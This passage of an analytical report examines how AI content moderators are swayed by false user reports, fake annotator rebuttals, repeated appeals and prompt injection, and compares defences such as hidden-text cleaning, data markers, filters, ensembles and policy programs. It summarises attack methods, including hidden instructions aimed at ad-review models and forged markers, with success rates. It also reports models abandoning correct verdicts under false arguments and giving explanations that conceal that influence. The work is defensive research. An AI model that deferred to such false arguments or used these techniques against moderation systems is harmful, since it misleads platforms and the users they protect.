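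User reports can also argue with a moderator, in this case for acting against a post. Under Article 16 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, someone who reports illegal content must give a sufficiently substantiated explanation of why it is illegal, so the report is a short legal argument. An honest report can still be wrong. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), 450 people reported posts, some with help from an AI assistant. When the assistant made mistakes, people who saw arguments for and against several laws picked the right law more often than people who saw a single suggested law with a reason.

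Dishonest reports are older than language models. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024) cites activists who used reports to get porn performers' Instagram accounts closed, and political groups that used them against rivals on Facebook. In *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a participant describes hateful people all falsely reporting the same person, for spam or something else, until the platform suspended the account. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses "weaponized" for reports aimed at a person and "poison reports" for false ones meant to make it harder for the platform to recognise true ones.

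The campaigns against individuals relied largely on the number of reports. If a moderator weighs reasons, one well-argued false report might achieve what used to take fifty clicks. Ignoring reports would still be a poor response. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) studied the question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers and found a high correlation between the reports a user filed and the reports that human inspectors upheld, so most reporters there seem to have been honest.

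### A false reviewer

The closest experiment to these situations is in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, where Lu and colleagues tested how reviewer notes affect a model's decisions. A model first labelled a post "hateful" or "normal". It then saw the post again with its own label and a note arguing for the wrong label, supposedly written by a trained human annotator, and had to decide again. *Whitewashing* notes defended hateful posts, and *smearing* notes attacked harmless ones.

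The notes came in four forms. A *direct* rebuttal only stated that the annotator had chosen the other label. A *rationale* rebuttal added a reason specific to the post, and a *boundary* rebuttal proposed a stricter or looser rule for what counts as hateful. A *combined* rebuttal included both a reason and a rule. Linguists wrote the rules, GPT-5.1 drafted the reasons, and people checked the reasons for plausibility.

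The posts came from two English datasets: the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which covers stereotypes and bias on social media, and the Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC), which focuses on indirectly expressed hate. The table gives accuracy on SBIC.

| Model | No rebuttal | Direct | Rationale | Boundary | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | 80.5% | 71.3% | 72.2% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84.8% | 64.7% | 60.7% | 43.7% | 51.6% |
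| Claude 4.5 | 85.6% | 41.8% | 49.1% | 38.3% | 37.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% | 74.2% | 47.0% | 67.3% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | 52.2% | 29.5% | 38.6% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0% | 24.2% | 6.1% | 11.7% | 4.2% |

Hateful and harmless posts count equally here, so a model that called everything hateful would score 50%, and one that always agreed with the annotator would score zero. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 started within a point of each other, but at worst GPT-5.1 lost about 20 points and Gemini 41. The results on IHC were similar, with GPT-5.1 falling from 76.2% to 52.7% and Gemini from 76.5% to 32.4%. A platform can therefore learn very little from a model's ordinary accuracy about how it will respond to a rebuttal.

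Claude 4.5 had the best starting score but fell to 41.8% when the annotator's note contained no argument. It did slightly better when the annotator gave a reason, so most of its losses seem to come from deferring to a supposed expert rather than from being persuaded by a bad argument. Deference can be useful, since a platform that employs trained reviewers presumably wants the model to take their judgment into account.

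Lu and colleagues also gave two models notes in the same forms that argued for the correct label. With the combined version, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on SBIC rose from about 76% to 97.3%, whereas the false version lowered it to 22.3%. On net, the model adopted nearly nine in ten true corrections and about seven in ten false ones, so it was only slightly more likely to follow a reviewer who was right.

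Reading the model's explanations would not reliably reveal the problem. When Qwen was asked afterwards to explain its decisions on SBIC posts under the combined rebuttal, 60.5% of its explanations acknowledged that the annotator had changed the model's decision. Under boundary rebuttals on IHC, only 7.9% did. Another 33.9% cited evidence in the post for the annotator's label, as if the model had simply read more carefully, so an auditor would see no sign of outside influence in them.

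### Smearing worked better on most models

In Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4, smearing flipped 57.0% of correct verdicts on SBIC and whitewashing flipped 20.5%, averaged over the four rebuttals. The gap was wider on IHC, with 67.3% for smearing and 13.9% for whitewashing. If AI moderators on platforms behave like this, false reports may be more dangerous than false excuses, although most research on attacks concerns content that gets past moderation.

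Lu and colleagues suggest that hateful posts often contain a clear signal that a rebuttal has to explain away, whereas nothing in a harmless post proves it harmless. One post labeled normal read only "still a white supremacist". GPT-5.1 changed its verdict after the annotator falsely claimed that the post supported white supremacy. But it is unclear whom the writer meant or whether the writer approved, so the wording alone doesn't settle whether the post is hateful. Some of the measured damage probably comes from posts like this.

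Llama 3.1 leaned the opposite way. On SBIC, a direct rebuttal reversed 86.2% of its correct "hateful" verdicts and 49.0% of its correct "normal" ones. Lu and colleagues describe such leanings as a stable signature of each model, but GPT-5.1 does not fit this well. Under the combined rebuttal, it lost more of its accuracy on hateful posts than on harmless ones on SBIC (27.7% against 21.7%), but less on IHC (20.0% against 41.5%). A platform would need to use its own content to test how well its moderator holds up against rebuttals of both "hateful" and "normal" verdicts.

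Larger models were not more resistant to the combined rebuttal either. Among three versions of Qwen3.5, the largest, with 9 billion parameters, had the highest accuracy on SBIC before the rebuttal (78.8%) and the lowest after it (19.6%). The smallest scored 42.6% after the rebuttal, but only because it labeled almost everything hateful.

### Asking the model to think again

Appeals can have several rounds, so Lu and colleagues sent GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B a second message after the first false note. In some trials, this message gave a false reason if the first note had given a false rule, and vice versa. In the control trials, it only asked the model to reconsider.

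The second argument lowered accuracy by a further 18.3% on average for GPT-5.1 and 30.2% for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.1 was least accurate when the reason came first and the rule second, while Qwen3-8B was least accurate when the rule came first.

The neutral request to reconsider did not undo the first note's effect. Qwen's accuracy changed by between 0.4% and 5.5%, but GPT-5.1's fell by a further 9.2% to 14.5%, at least half as much as it fell after a second false argument. Much of the drop after a second false argument may therefore have come from GPT-5.1 having to answer again with the false note still in the conversation. The request is also not perfectly neutral, because people seldom ask someone to reconsider an answer they think is right. A platform that questions its moderator a second time as a safety check could make verdicts worse.

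### Three attempts at repair

Lu and colleagues tried three defences on Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 under the combined rebuttal. In the *hedge*, a second annotator's note argued for the correct label and appeared before the false one. The other two came after the model had already changed its verdict. A *sanity* prompt asked it to check its label and ignore any instructions in the annotator's note, and an *independence* prompt told it to set the annotator's opinion aside and judge only the post and the definition of hate. These are Qwen's results on SBIC:

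| Condition | Overall accuracy | Hateful posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rebuttal | 75.9% | 85.2% | 66.6% |
| False rebuttal, no defence | 22.3% | 38.1% | 6.4% |
| Hedge | 53.7% | 99.8% | 7.6% |
| Sanity prompt | 28.3% | 35.4% | 21.1% |
| Independence prompt | 44.3% | 41.6% | 47.0% |

The hedge has the best overall score, but it hardly worked as a defence. When shown two annotators who disagreed, Qwen called nearly every post hateful, so it was right about the hateful posts and wrong about more than nine in ten of the others. Lu and colleagues interpret this as choosing the more cautious label. Gemma 4 did much the same, and its accuracy on harmless posts was lower than with no defence. The hedge also needs an argument for the correct label, which a platform cannot reliably supply when it does not yet know which label is correct.

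The two prompts mainly restored accuracy on harmless posts, partly because the attack had done the most damage there. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the attack had also cut Qwen's accuracy on hateful posts to less than half its original level, and the prompts barely improved it. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to each model's built-in bias towards one label, which the prompts did not change. On Gemma 4, neither prompt raised overall accuracy by more than three points.

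Fine-tuning on examples of such rebuttals helped much more. Under the combined attack, three small open models scored between 84.6% and 86.2% on SBIC, up from between 4.2% and 32.9%. Their accuracy without an attack also rose, to about 87%. But the attack resembled the training examples. Lu and colleagues also do not report whether the trained models still accepted honest corrections, so the models may simply have learned to ignore reviewers.

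### Would an appeal have the same effect?

Applying these results to appeals is an inference. The false notes were presented as the work of a trained reviewer. An appeal comes from the person who wrote the post, who has an interest in the outcome, so a moderator might reasonably trust it less. The models also worked from a one-sentence definition of hate and gave one-word answers, whereas a platform's moderator may have a long policy and room to reason. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 have all since been succeeded by newer models. Other experiments make the inference more plausible.

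Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested how models respond to an ordinary user who disagrees. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with another model's reasoning for a different answer. In one version the challenge came as the user's next message, and in the other the model saw both answers side by side and picked the better one. GPT-4.1 abandoned 23.5% of its correct answers when the user objected and 13.4% when it compared the two. Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 80.3% and 43.4%. Seven of the eight models gave way more often in conversation, though for one of them the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini gave way more often in the side-by-side comparison.

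A model can yield to someone who claims no expertise, partly because the objection comes as a reply. For appeals, this suggests giving the original verdict and the user's case to a fresh model as two positions to compare, instead of continuing the same conversation. Across all eight models, this side-by-side comparison did best at correcting wrong answers while preserving right ones. It was still far from safe, as Llama abandoned more than two in five correct answers.

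The style of the challenge also mattered. When the user casually asserted, without a reason, that another answer was right, the models abandoned 75.7% of their correct answers, compared with 45.2% for a formal challenge with full reasoning and 16.4% for a formal one with no reasoning. The weak effect of the formal, unexplained challenge is consistent with Lu and colleagues' SBIC tests, where direct rebuttal was the least harmful of the four for every model except Claude 4.5. The strong effect of the casual version is harder to explain, but the models may have treated a flat assertion as an instruction about what to answer.

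In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) removed most of this social pressure by presenting the wrong argument anonymously. On 2,052 academic questions, GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4% of its correct answers and Llama 3.1 8B gave up 97.3%. The same models lost similar shares of their accuracy to the false annotator's combined rebuttal (24.5% and 94.3%), which suggests that some models are easily swayed whoever is speaking. The two tests did not agree for every model, since the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 gave up fewer correct answers to anonymous arguments than the 4-billion-parameter version but was less accurate after a false annotator's arguments.

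The two studies of academic questions also had different results on argument length. Kim and Khashabi found that fuller reasoning always persuaded more. Nikeghbal and colleagues varied the argument from one sentence to ten and found almost no change on average, because some models gave in more often to long arguments and others slightly less often. Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the flip rate for all seven models, by 7.1 points on average. An appellant could try something similar by claiming that the moderator had accepted the same reasoning before.

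Records of real appeals don't show how often false arguments succeed. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, totals very large platforms' own published reports and finds that the platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they ruled on in the second half of 2025, or 39%. That total doesn't separate corrected mistakes from successful false arguments. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out that the second review shares the platform's policy, training and tools, so a reversal is a concession by the platform, not proof of the right answer. The paper proposes using reversals to put a bound on the quality of moderation, because the bound remains valid, though it may be loose, when only some people appeal. Successful false appeals would be a separate problem, because the records would count each one as an error the platform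 had corrected.

### What a rejection teaches

An adversary who tries again can do better than guess, because the public policy lists the exceptions and the platform's response shows how the last attempt went.

Suppose the capsule ad could have failed any one of sixteen conditions. If the platform only says "rejected", an advertiser who fixes one condition at a time will need eight or nine tries on average to find the right one. If the platform explains that the ad makes a cure claim without a licence, the advertiser knows at once what to change. This helps an honest seller, who would remove the claim or send in a real licence, but it also helps a dishonest one, who would invent a licence number. In Europe, the law requires platforms to give such an explanation.

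Meta's *Customer support* page shows an AI assistant's chat window with an option to request a review and an explanation of why Meta removed a post. Such an explanation may also mislead an adversary, since the reasons a model writes are not always what produced its verdict. If adding the licence claim doesn't change the verdict, the advertiser still learns that the claim didn't work.

Platforms sometimes give users feedback before a post is published. Meta warns users when its automated systems detect a possible violation in a draft, so that they can edit it first. According to the Oversight Board, over 100 million pieces of content triggered these warnings in twelve weeks of 2023. The warning helps someone who got carried away in an argument, but it also lets an adversary keep editing until no warning appears. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* raises this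 worry about tools that give feedback before posting, and adds that some abusers might treat the feedback as a game.

### Twenty tries at 5%

Suppose a banned ad has a 5% chance of getting past the moderator, and the advertiser can submit it repeatedly. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $n = 20$, the chance of failing every time is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. A moderator that stops 95% of banned ads would therefore let at least one ad through from about 64% of advertisers who try 20 times.

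In practice, repeated tries are not independent. If the advertiser resubmits the identical ad to a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, the twentieth try will fail as the first did. Platforms can also recognise copies. Meta keeps banks of images and videos that reviewers have already ruled on, and applies the earlier decision to any match. This stops simple resubmission but also repeats reviewers' mistakes. After a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank, Meta removed copies of it across the platform, and 98% of the 215 users who appealed won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case. A false report that got a harmless image into such a bank could remove every copy of it.

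A 5% average can also hide large differences between ads. If one ad in twenty always passes and the others never do, twenty tries work no better than one. If half of all ads have a 10% chance per try and the other half have none, about 44% of ads pass within twenty tries. Any such variation brings the total below 64%, because the ads still failing after several tries are mostly those with little chance of passing.

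The arguments in Lu and colleagues' experiment overlapped in this way. On SBIC, false reasons flipped 683 of Gemma 4's correct verdicts and false rules flipped 240, but about 202 posts were in both groups. Trying both kinds of argument separately would have raised the total only from 683 to about 721. The two kinds overlapped less on GPT-5.1, where the published overlap implies that trying a second kind would have added about 40% to the total.

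An adversary who learns from rejections can succeed in fewer tries. If the chance of success rises by one percentage point after each rejection, from 5% on the first try to 14% on the tenth, the chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is about 63%, almost the same as in twenty tries without learning. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that picking the most effective of several models' arguments for each question raised flip rates by up to 23.6 percentage points over arguments that the target model had written itself. They chose the best arguments after seeing the results, which an advertiser could do only by using up tries or by practising on a similar model elsewhere.

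Limiting the number of tries reduces the advertiser's chance of success more than modestly improving the moderator does. With one submission and one appeal, a 5% chance per try gives an overall chance of just under 10%. If the chance per try were halved to 2.5% but the advertiser had twenty tries, the overall chance would be about 40%. Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses wave of sudden channel bans* reports that YouTube allows one appeal for each channel it terminates, within a year, and sends standard automated responses to any further appeals. Maynard notes that the Digital Services Act also lets platforms suspend people who persistently abuse the complaints process.

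These limits work only if the platform recognises who is trying. An advertiser with ten accounts and two tries on each still gets twenty tries, unless the platform connects the accounts through payment details or the shop they all link to. Each new account also costs something. If every try needed a new web domain at about $10, the price in Litvak's phishing study, and had a 5% chance of approval, each approval would cost $200 on average, enough to deter only some sellers.

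Limits on appeals don't stop false reports, because each reporter is, or appears to be, a different person. Twenty accounts can report the same harmless post, each with its own argument, and only one has to persuade the moderator. If every new report reopens the case and each has a 5% chance of succeeding, the same arithmetic as in the advertiser's case gives a 64% chance that the post comes down. A platform can reduce this risk by reviewing all the reports on a post together, and by reopening a settled case only when a report contains a new, checkable fact.

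## Which defences work while the policy stays in the prompt?

To make each verdict more reliable while keeping the policy in the prompt, a platform can change what the model receives, train it differently, or check its answer against other models. Limiting the number of tries does not make individual verdicts more reliable.

### Showing the model what users see

The scammer selling "military glasses" hid text for an AI ad reviewer in the page's code, where customers would not see it. A platform can remove such text before the model gets the page. To find hidden text, Khodayari and colleagues loaded each page in a browser, waited 30 seconds for its scripts to run, and checked whether any text was too small to read, nearly the same colour as the background, cut off or covered by something else. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of injections in social-web content, reports that models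 followed fewer injected instructions after this kind of cleaning, which also replaced lookalike and invisible characters.

Checking the code alone is not enough, because fonts can make the letters on screen differ from the ones software extracts, as *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes. Models also differ in which invisible characters they can read. In *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), OpenAI's models were better at decoding one scheme and Anthropic's at another. A platform that changes its model should therefore test its filter again.

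Cleaning removes hidden arguments as well as hidden instructions, and honest advertisers lose little, because they rarely need to justify an ad in text that customers can't see. Attackers can also hide instructions in image descriptions, but a platform should check these instead of deleting them, because screen readers read them aloud to blind users.

A platform can also give the model untrusted text as an image and keep the operator's instructions as ordinary text. The idea is that training teaches models to follow written instructions but mostly to describe images. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with attacks pooled from two automated methods and 144 hours of work by human experts. On a set of banking tasks, the attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 97.6% of cases when the untrusted content was text and 9.5% when it was an image. The rate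 fell from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100% to 97.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

How well rendering text as an image protects a moderator also depends on what the attacker wants. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B followed commands to add a line to its answer 73.8% of the time in text and 5.0% in images. For commands to replace the answer, which are closer to what a dishonest advertiser wants, the rates were 98.7% and 78.0%. The other five models almost never replaced their answers when the command was in an image. Rendering doesn't help if the post is already an image, or if it makes a false licence claim, which is as easy to read in a picture as in text.

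### Marking the content as data

The next defence places markers around the content and tells the model that everything between them is material to judge. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this defence on three current models that sorted news articles by topic. They added a note to each article claiming that editors had verified a different topic and that this label was certain.

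Without a defence, the note changed the answer on essentially every article. A brief warning not to follow instructions in the article made almost no difference. Markers with explicit rules cut the note's success rate to 2% on Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, but only to 33% on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. For gpt-6-luna the rules came after the question, and moving them to the system message, the part of the input reserved for the operator, cut the rate to 3%.

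The position of the rules mattered even more when an attacker forged the closing marker to make the note seem to be outside the article. The forgery worked 89% of the time on gpt-6-luna when the rules came after the question and 4% when they were in the system message. A platform can make forgery harder by generating a random marker for each item, as *MetaPI* (2026) does, because nobody writing a post in advance can know the marker.

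The note about the editors was partly an embedded argument, since it gave a reason for the label. Markers could stop it because an article's topic does not depend on what an editor has verified, so the model could ignore the note without losing any information it needed to choose a label. For the same reason, markers might stop a false claim that staff have already approved an ad.

If the capsule ad contains both an order to approve it and a false licence claim, a moderator that treats the whole ad as data can ignore the order but still has to consider the claim. Marking the claim as data does not show whether it is true.

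Even perfect separation of instructions from data can leave the moderator open to a false argument. Rewriting the content before it reaches the moderator does not solve this either. *PARSE* (2026) notes that paraphrasing changes legitimate claims of authority along with planted ones.

### Repeating the task and training the model

Some developers repeat the task after the content, in case a long post makes the model less likely to follow it. In *Reasoning Hijacking*, Liu and colleagues tested this against the overrides and false criteria described earlier. On toxic comments, repeating the task cut the flip rate for the combined override on Qwen3-4B from 55.2% to 30.5%, but the rate for false criteria rose slightly, from 89.9% to 91.5%. On the larger Gemma-3-27B, it helped against neither attack, and the combined override still worked every time.

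Reminding the model of its task is unlikely to stop false criteria, because the model is still doing the task. In a spam test, the researchers told Gemma to answer in a particular data format. It did so 98% of the time under false criteria, compared with at most 49% under the overrides, so it was still following the operator's instructions while using the attacker's definition of spam.

Developers can also train a model to rank the operator's instructions above anything in the content. Training on *IH-Challenge* (2026), an OpenAI dataset, made GPT-5-Mini more resistant to attacks it had not seen in training, including fake system messages. Resistance can vary with where the conflicting text appears. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley and Kan (2026) found that models followed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time, but followed the user over text returned by a tool only 69.6% of the time.

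Liu and colleagues also tested two such training methods, StruQ and SecAlign. The table shows flip rates.

| Added text | Toxic comments, StruQ | Toxic comments, SecAlign | Spam, StruQ | Spam, SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined override | 18.1% | 2.1% | 16.5% | 12.2% |
| Gradual change of subject | 12.3% | 15.4% | 39.6% | 84.8% |
| False criteria | 47.3% | 15.2% | 58.9% | 55.3% |

False criteria usually did better than the overrides here too, but SecAlign held them to 15.2% on toxic comments. The gradual change of subject was the most successful attack on SecAlign's spam filter. Training doesn't reliably stop embedded instructions, though it may sometimes help against embedded arguments.

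### Screening, and attackers who adapt

A platform can use a filter to check content for text addressed to the moderator before the moderator reads it. The filter may block the whole item or remove only the suspicious part. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such filters and a trained model, SecAlign++, on 13 datasets for tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents. The attacker tried to insert phishing links, advertisements or fake error messages into the answers.

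The fixed attack combined several known override techniques. In the adaptive attack, another language model rewrote the injected text in ten styles, then kept revising it. It made the text subtler if the defence had caught it and more forceful if the target model had ignored it. The last column shows a separate test on one question-answering dataset, in which the attacker planted false information supporting a wrong answer.

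| Defence | What it does | Task score, no attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | False information succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 72% | 99% | 81% |
| PISanitizer | Cuts out text | 74% | 4% | 86% | 67% |
| DataFilter | Cuts out text | 63% | 22% | 58% | 78% |
| PromptArmor | Cuts out text | 74% | 58% | 92% | 82% |
| SecAlign++ | Trains the model | 58% | 7% | 21% | 58% |
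| DataSentinel | Blocks items | 55% | 12% | 45% | 44% |
| PromptGuard | Blocks items | 66% | 25% | 92% | 74% |
| PIGuard | Blocks items | 72% | 22% | 79% | 81% |
| AttentionTracker | Blocks items | 15% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

PISanitizer looks excellent against the fixed attack but nearly useless against the adaptive one. AttentionTracker stopped almost every attack, but only by blocking most clean documents too. That is discouraging because *Reasoning Hijacking* suggests detecting false criteria with the same kind of signal, a measure of how much attention the model pays to its original instructions.

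False information is the closest of these attacks to a false licence claim, and most of the filters barely reduced it. They look for signs that someone is giving the model orders, and a false statement need not contain any. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own products in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and that screening for them becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore tries to limit the damage a deceived agent can do, for instance by having the agent ask the user before it sends information to a third party. This helps a moderator less, because the attacker wants to change the verdict itself.

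The results for adaptive attacks fit earlier work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that when the defence was to mark the content or repeat the task, success rates were as low as 1% for fixed attacks but above 95% when the attacker searched for an attack that worked.

PIArena's main comparison used a small model, Qwen3-4B, and larger models may need less protection. Without any of these filters, a plain injected request on one dataset succeeded 83% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 70% against GPT-5 and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some newer models are much harder to attack. In Zhang and colleagues' banking tests, the whole pool of attacks succeeded in only 14.3% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7 and 19.0% on GPT-5.5, even with untrusted text left as text. Those attacks gave the models orders, so the improvement may not extend to attacks that make false claims.

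### Asking several models

In the news test, when the note had changed one language model's answer, a second language model chose the same wrong topic 99% to 100% of the time, so comparing the two models' answers would have caught almost none of these errors. Asking the same model again in different words did not help either. Sending uncertain answers to people, with the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary articles, missed 95% to 100% of the wrong answers that the note had caused.

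Jev 1.14, a model that chooses among set options and cannot write text, did better, picking the attacker's topic in only 10% to 12% of these cases. When Yao and colleagues flagged disagreements between Jev and either Kimi-K3 or Qwen3.8-Flash, they missed only about one in nine of the note's successes. The check could not keep false alarms within the target for gpt-6-luna, because Jev disagreed with that model too often about ordinary articles.

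The most detailed test of a combined defence on social media is *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026). Three models classified Twitter accounts, 1,000 run by bots and 1,000 by people, based on their profiles and posts. Llama-3-8B was right 90.8% of the time and Gemma-7B 89.3%. Mistral-7B scored 52.0%, about the same as guessing, because it labelled nearly every account human.

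In one of their two attacks on the detectors, Orenstein and Birman disguised the bots' posts by having a language model rewrite them to look more human. The model sometimes used examples of real users, feedback from a classifier, or advice about sentiment and topic. Llama's average accuracy fell to between 81% and 89%, depending on the method, and Gemma's to between 57% and 64%. In the worst case, Gemma scored 50.1%.

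The injection attacks added text telling the model not to label the account a bot, to refuse the task on safety grounds, or to produce endless output. Average accuracy fell to 48.8% for Llama and 46.6% for Gemma. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 48%, matches Gemma's relative fall from 89% to 47%.

Accuracy understates this damage because half of the accounts were human and the attacks did not affect them. Gemma caught 86.5% of the bots before the injections and an average of just over 1% afterwards. The prompt already repeated the task after each account's posts, but this defence did not prevent the drop.

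No added defence worked against every attack. A simple warning that the content might have been manipulated made both Llama and Gemma less accurate under injection, in some cases because they began calling almost every human a bot. Llama did best with a "known answer" check, in which the prompt also asks for a set phrase. A reply without that phrase suggests that something has diverted the model. The check raised Llama's average accuracy under injection to 86.3%, but only to 63.4% against injections that told it not to label the account a bot.

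Orenstein and Birman therefore combined several defences in an ensemble called LSABRE, which works in three steps:

1. Several models, each with its own prompt, look for signs of rewriting or injection and vote on whether someone has manipulated the account's content.
2. If they flag the account, the system adds defensive instructions to the classification prompt, such as a description of typical manipulation, some examples or a known-answer check.
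3. The bot detector then classifies the account. Accounts that the first group does not flag skip the second step.

| | Accuracy | Bots caught | Humans wrongly called bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 90.0% | 92.9% | 12.9% |
| After the attacks, no ensemble | 72.5% | 56.1% | 11.1% |
| After the attacks, with LSABRE | 86.2% | 85.5% | 13.0% |

These figures leave out Mistral as a bot detector. The ensemble recovered most of the lost accuracy with almost no increase in false positives over the original detectors. But the researchers chose its members by how well they had done against the same kinds of attack, and reported no test in which an attacker adapted to the finished ensemble. All three models are small and date from 2023 or 2024. When Orenstein and Birman repeated the baseline test about six months later, Llama's accuracy had fallen by 6 points and Gemma's by 10 without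 any attack, so a difference of a few points may not mean much.

The attacks also tested disguise and instructions to the detector, but not false reasons, such as a company's untrue claim that it holds a medicine licence. Several models may detect an instruction in an account's posts, but they have no more information than one model about whether the company holds the licence.

### What 13% false positives would mean

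Half of the accounts in the study were bots. If the share on a platform is $b$, and LSABRE still catches 85.5% of bots and wrongly flags 13% of humans, its precision is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.855\,b}{0.855\,b+0.13\,(1-b)}$$

For a platform with a million accounts, this gives:

| Share of accounts that are bots | Bots caught | Humans flagged | Flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
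| 50% | 427,500 | 65,000 | 87% |
| 5% | 42,750 | 123,500 | 26% |
| 1% | 8,550 | 128,700 | 6% |

If 1% of accounts were bots, the system would wrongly flag about 15 people for every bot it caught. Its accuracy would still be 87%, but a system that labelled every account human would be 99% accurate. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for even half of the flagged accounts to be bots.

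A platform could use such a system to choose accounts for further checks, but it couldn't justify suspending every account the system flagged. The same arithmetic applies to screening posts for text aimed at a moderator. If such text is rare, most of the posts a filter blocks will be innocent even if its false-positive rate is small, including posts by people quoting or discussing prompt injection.

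### What OpenAI advises moderators

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the online-safety organisation ROOST, tells developers to put the policy in the system message and the content in the user message. It also recommends clear definitions, borderline examples, a rule for which instruction takes precedence when two conflict, and a way to send ambiguous cases to a person.

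Separating the policy from the content fits the news test, in which rules in the system message held up best. But one of the guide's own templates ends the policy prompt with a space for the content, which undoes the separation. The guide does not mention prompt injection or tell developers to mark the content as untrusted. It also does not explain what the model should do with a claim that would change the verdict if true.

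The guide's advice on ambiguity could limit the harm if an unsupported claim led to human review. But its sample spam policy lowers the severity of an unclear case by one level while someone seeks clarification. This protects honest users, though it also gives spammers a reason to make clear spam look ambiguous.

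## Can the policy be kept where the content cannot argue with it?

The defences tried so far leave the rules and the post in one input, so the model still has to determine which text to follow. A platform can instead take most of the rules out of that input by asking the model narrow questions about the content and having ordinary code apply the policy to the answers. Each question, with its fixed set of possible answers, is a *predicate*, and the code that combines the answers into a verdict is a *policy program*.

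The idea predates the current models. *Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering* (Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues, 2023) described a LinkedIn design that split a policy into yes-or-no questions. It was meant to cope with policy changes, to which automated systems often adapted badly. The design also limits what a post can argue about.

### Four places for the policy

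| Where the policy is | What the model reads | What an argument in the content can reach |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | The whole policy and the content | Every definition and exception, and the verdict itself |
| In a classifier's weights | The content | Nothing as an argument, though its words may shift the score |
| In code that combines narrow answers | One question and the text it concerns | The answer to each question |
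| In a separate decision that also uses outside facts | One question and the text it concerns | Only the answers that the platform takes from the content |

Arguments don't persuade a fixed classifier, but it can't take account of an honest seller's licence either.

The third arrangement removes less of the policy from the prompt than it seems to. A model that has to answer "Does this ad claim to cure a disease?" needs a definition of a cure, and that definition is part of the policy, in the same prompt as the ad. The company selling plant-extract capsules can still argue about it. An appeal to fairness or a claim that staff have approved the ad is less likely to work, because the model isn't deciding whether the ad may run.

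In the fourth arrangement, the code can also look up facts in a public register, the account's history or the shop's sales records. For those facts, it ignores what the ad claims.

### How SCOPE builds a policy program

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), published in October by two employees of the AI company Plurai, describes a method for building policy programs automatically. A finished program consists of predicates, extractors and Python code. The predicates go to a small, cheap model that returns only a label. The extractors are ordinary functions that count words or pick out a passage. The Python code chooses which text each predicate applies to and turns the answers into a verdict.

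The search for a program works like this:

1. It starts with the written policy and between 39 and 103 examples that people have labelled. The first program is a single predicate, the whole policy applied to the whole input.
2. The small model runs the program on every example. The system records each question, the text it applied to and the answer.
3. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, works backwards from each wrong verdict to the answer or the line of code that caused it. It then rewords or splits a predicate, adds an extractor or rewrites the code. It has to justify each change by a clause in the policy.
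4. Two "adversaries", also run by Opus, write new examples on which the program and the policy are likely to disagree. One looks for clauses that the whole program gets wrong and the other tests one predicate at a time.
5. A "teacher" model labels each new example from the full policy without seeing the label its writer intended. The example joins the pool only if the two labels match.
6. The cycle repeats for up to eight rounds, and the search keeps the program that did best on the original examples.

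One customer-service policy requires the agent to transfer a customer to a person after the customer has raised the same unsolved problem three times. A program from partway through a search checks whether the agent followed this rule. Its first predicate uses the whole conversation to check whether the customer has raised the problem three times. Its second uses only the agent's last reply, isolated by an extractor, to check whether the agent connects the customer to a person. The program marks the agent correct if the two results match.

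The customer's text cannot affect the second answer, because the model answers without seeing it. The first predicate has weaker protection because the model can still read the customer's own claim about how often they have asked, although the predicate includes an instruction not to rely on it.

### What SCOPE achieved

Mazza and Levi tested four tasks, none of which is moderation of a public platform. *Coaching* audits an automated critic of fitness messages, and *Escalation* is the customer-service task. *Plan* checks a research plan at the end of a long record of an AI agent's work. *Tile-match* identifies which parts of a financial dashboard a user means. It is scored by the overlap between the chosen and the correct parts, and the other three tasks are scored by accuracy.

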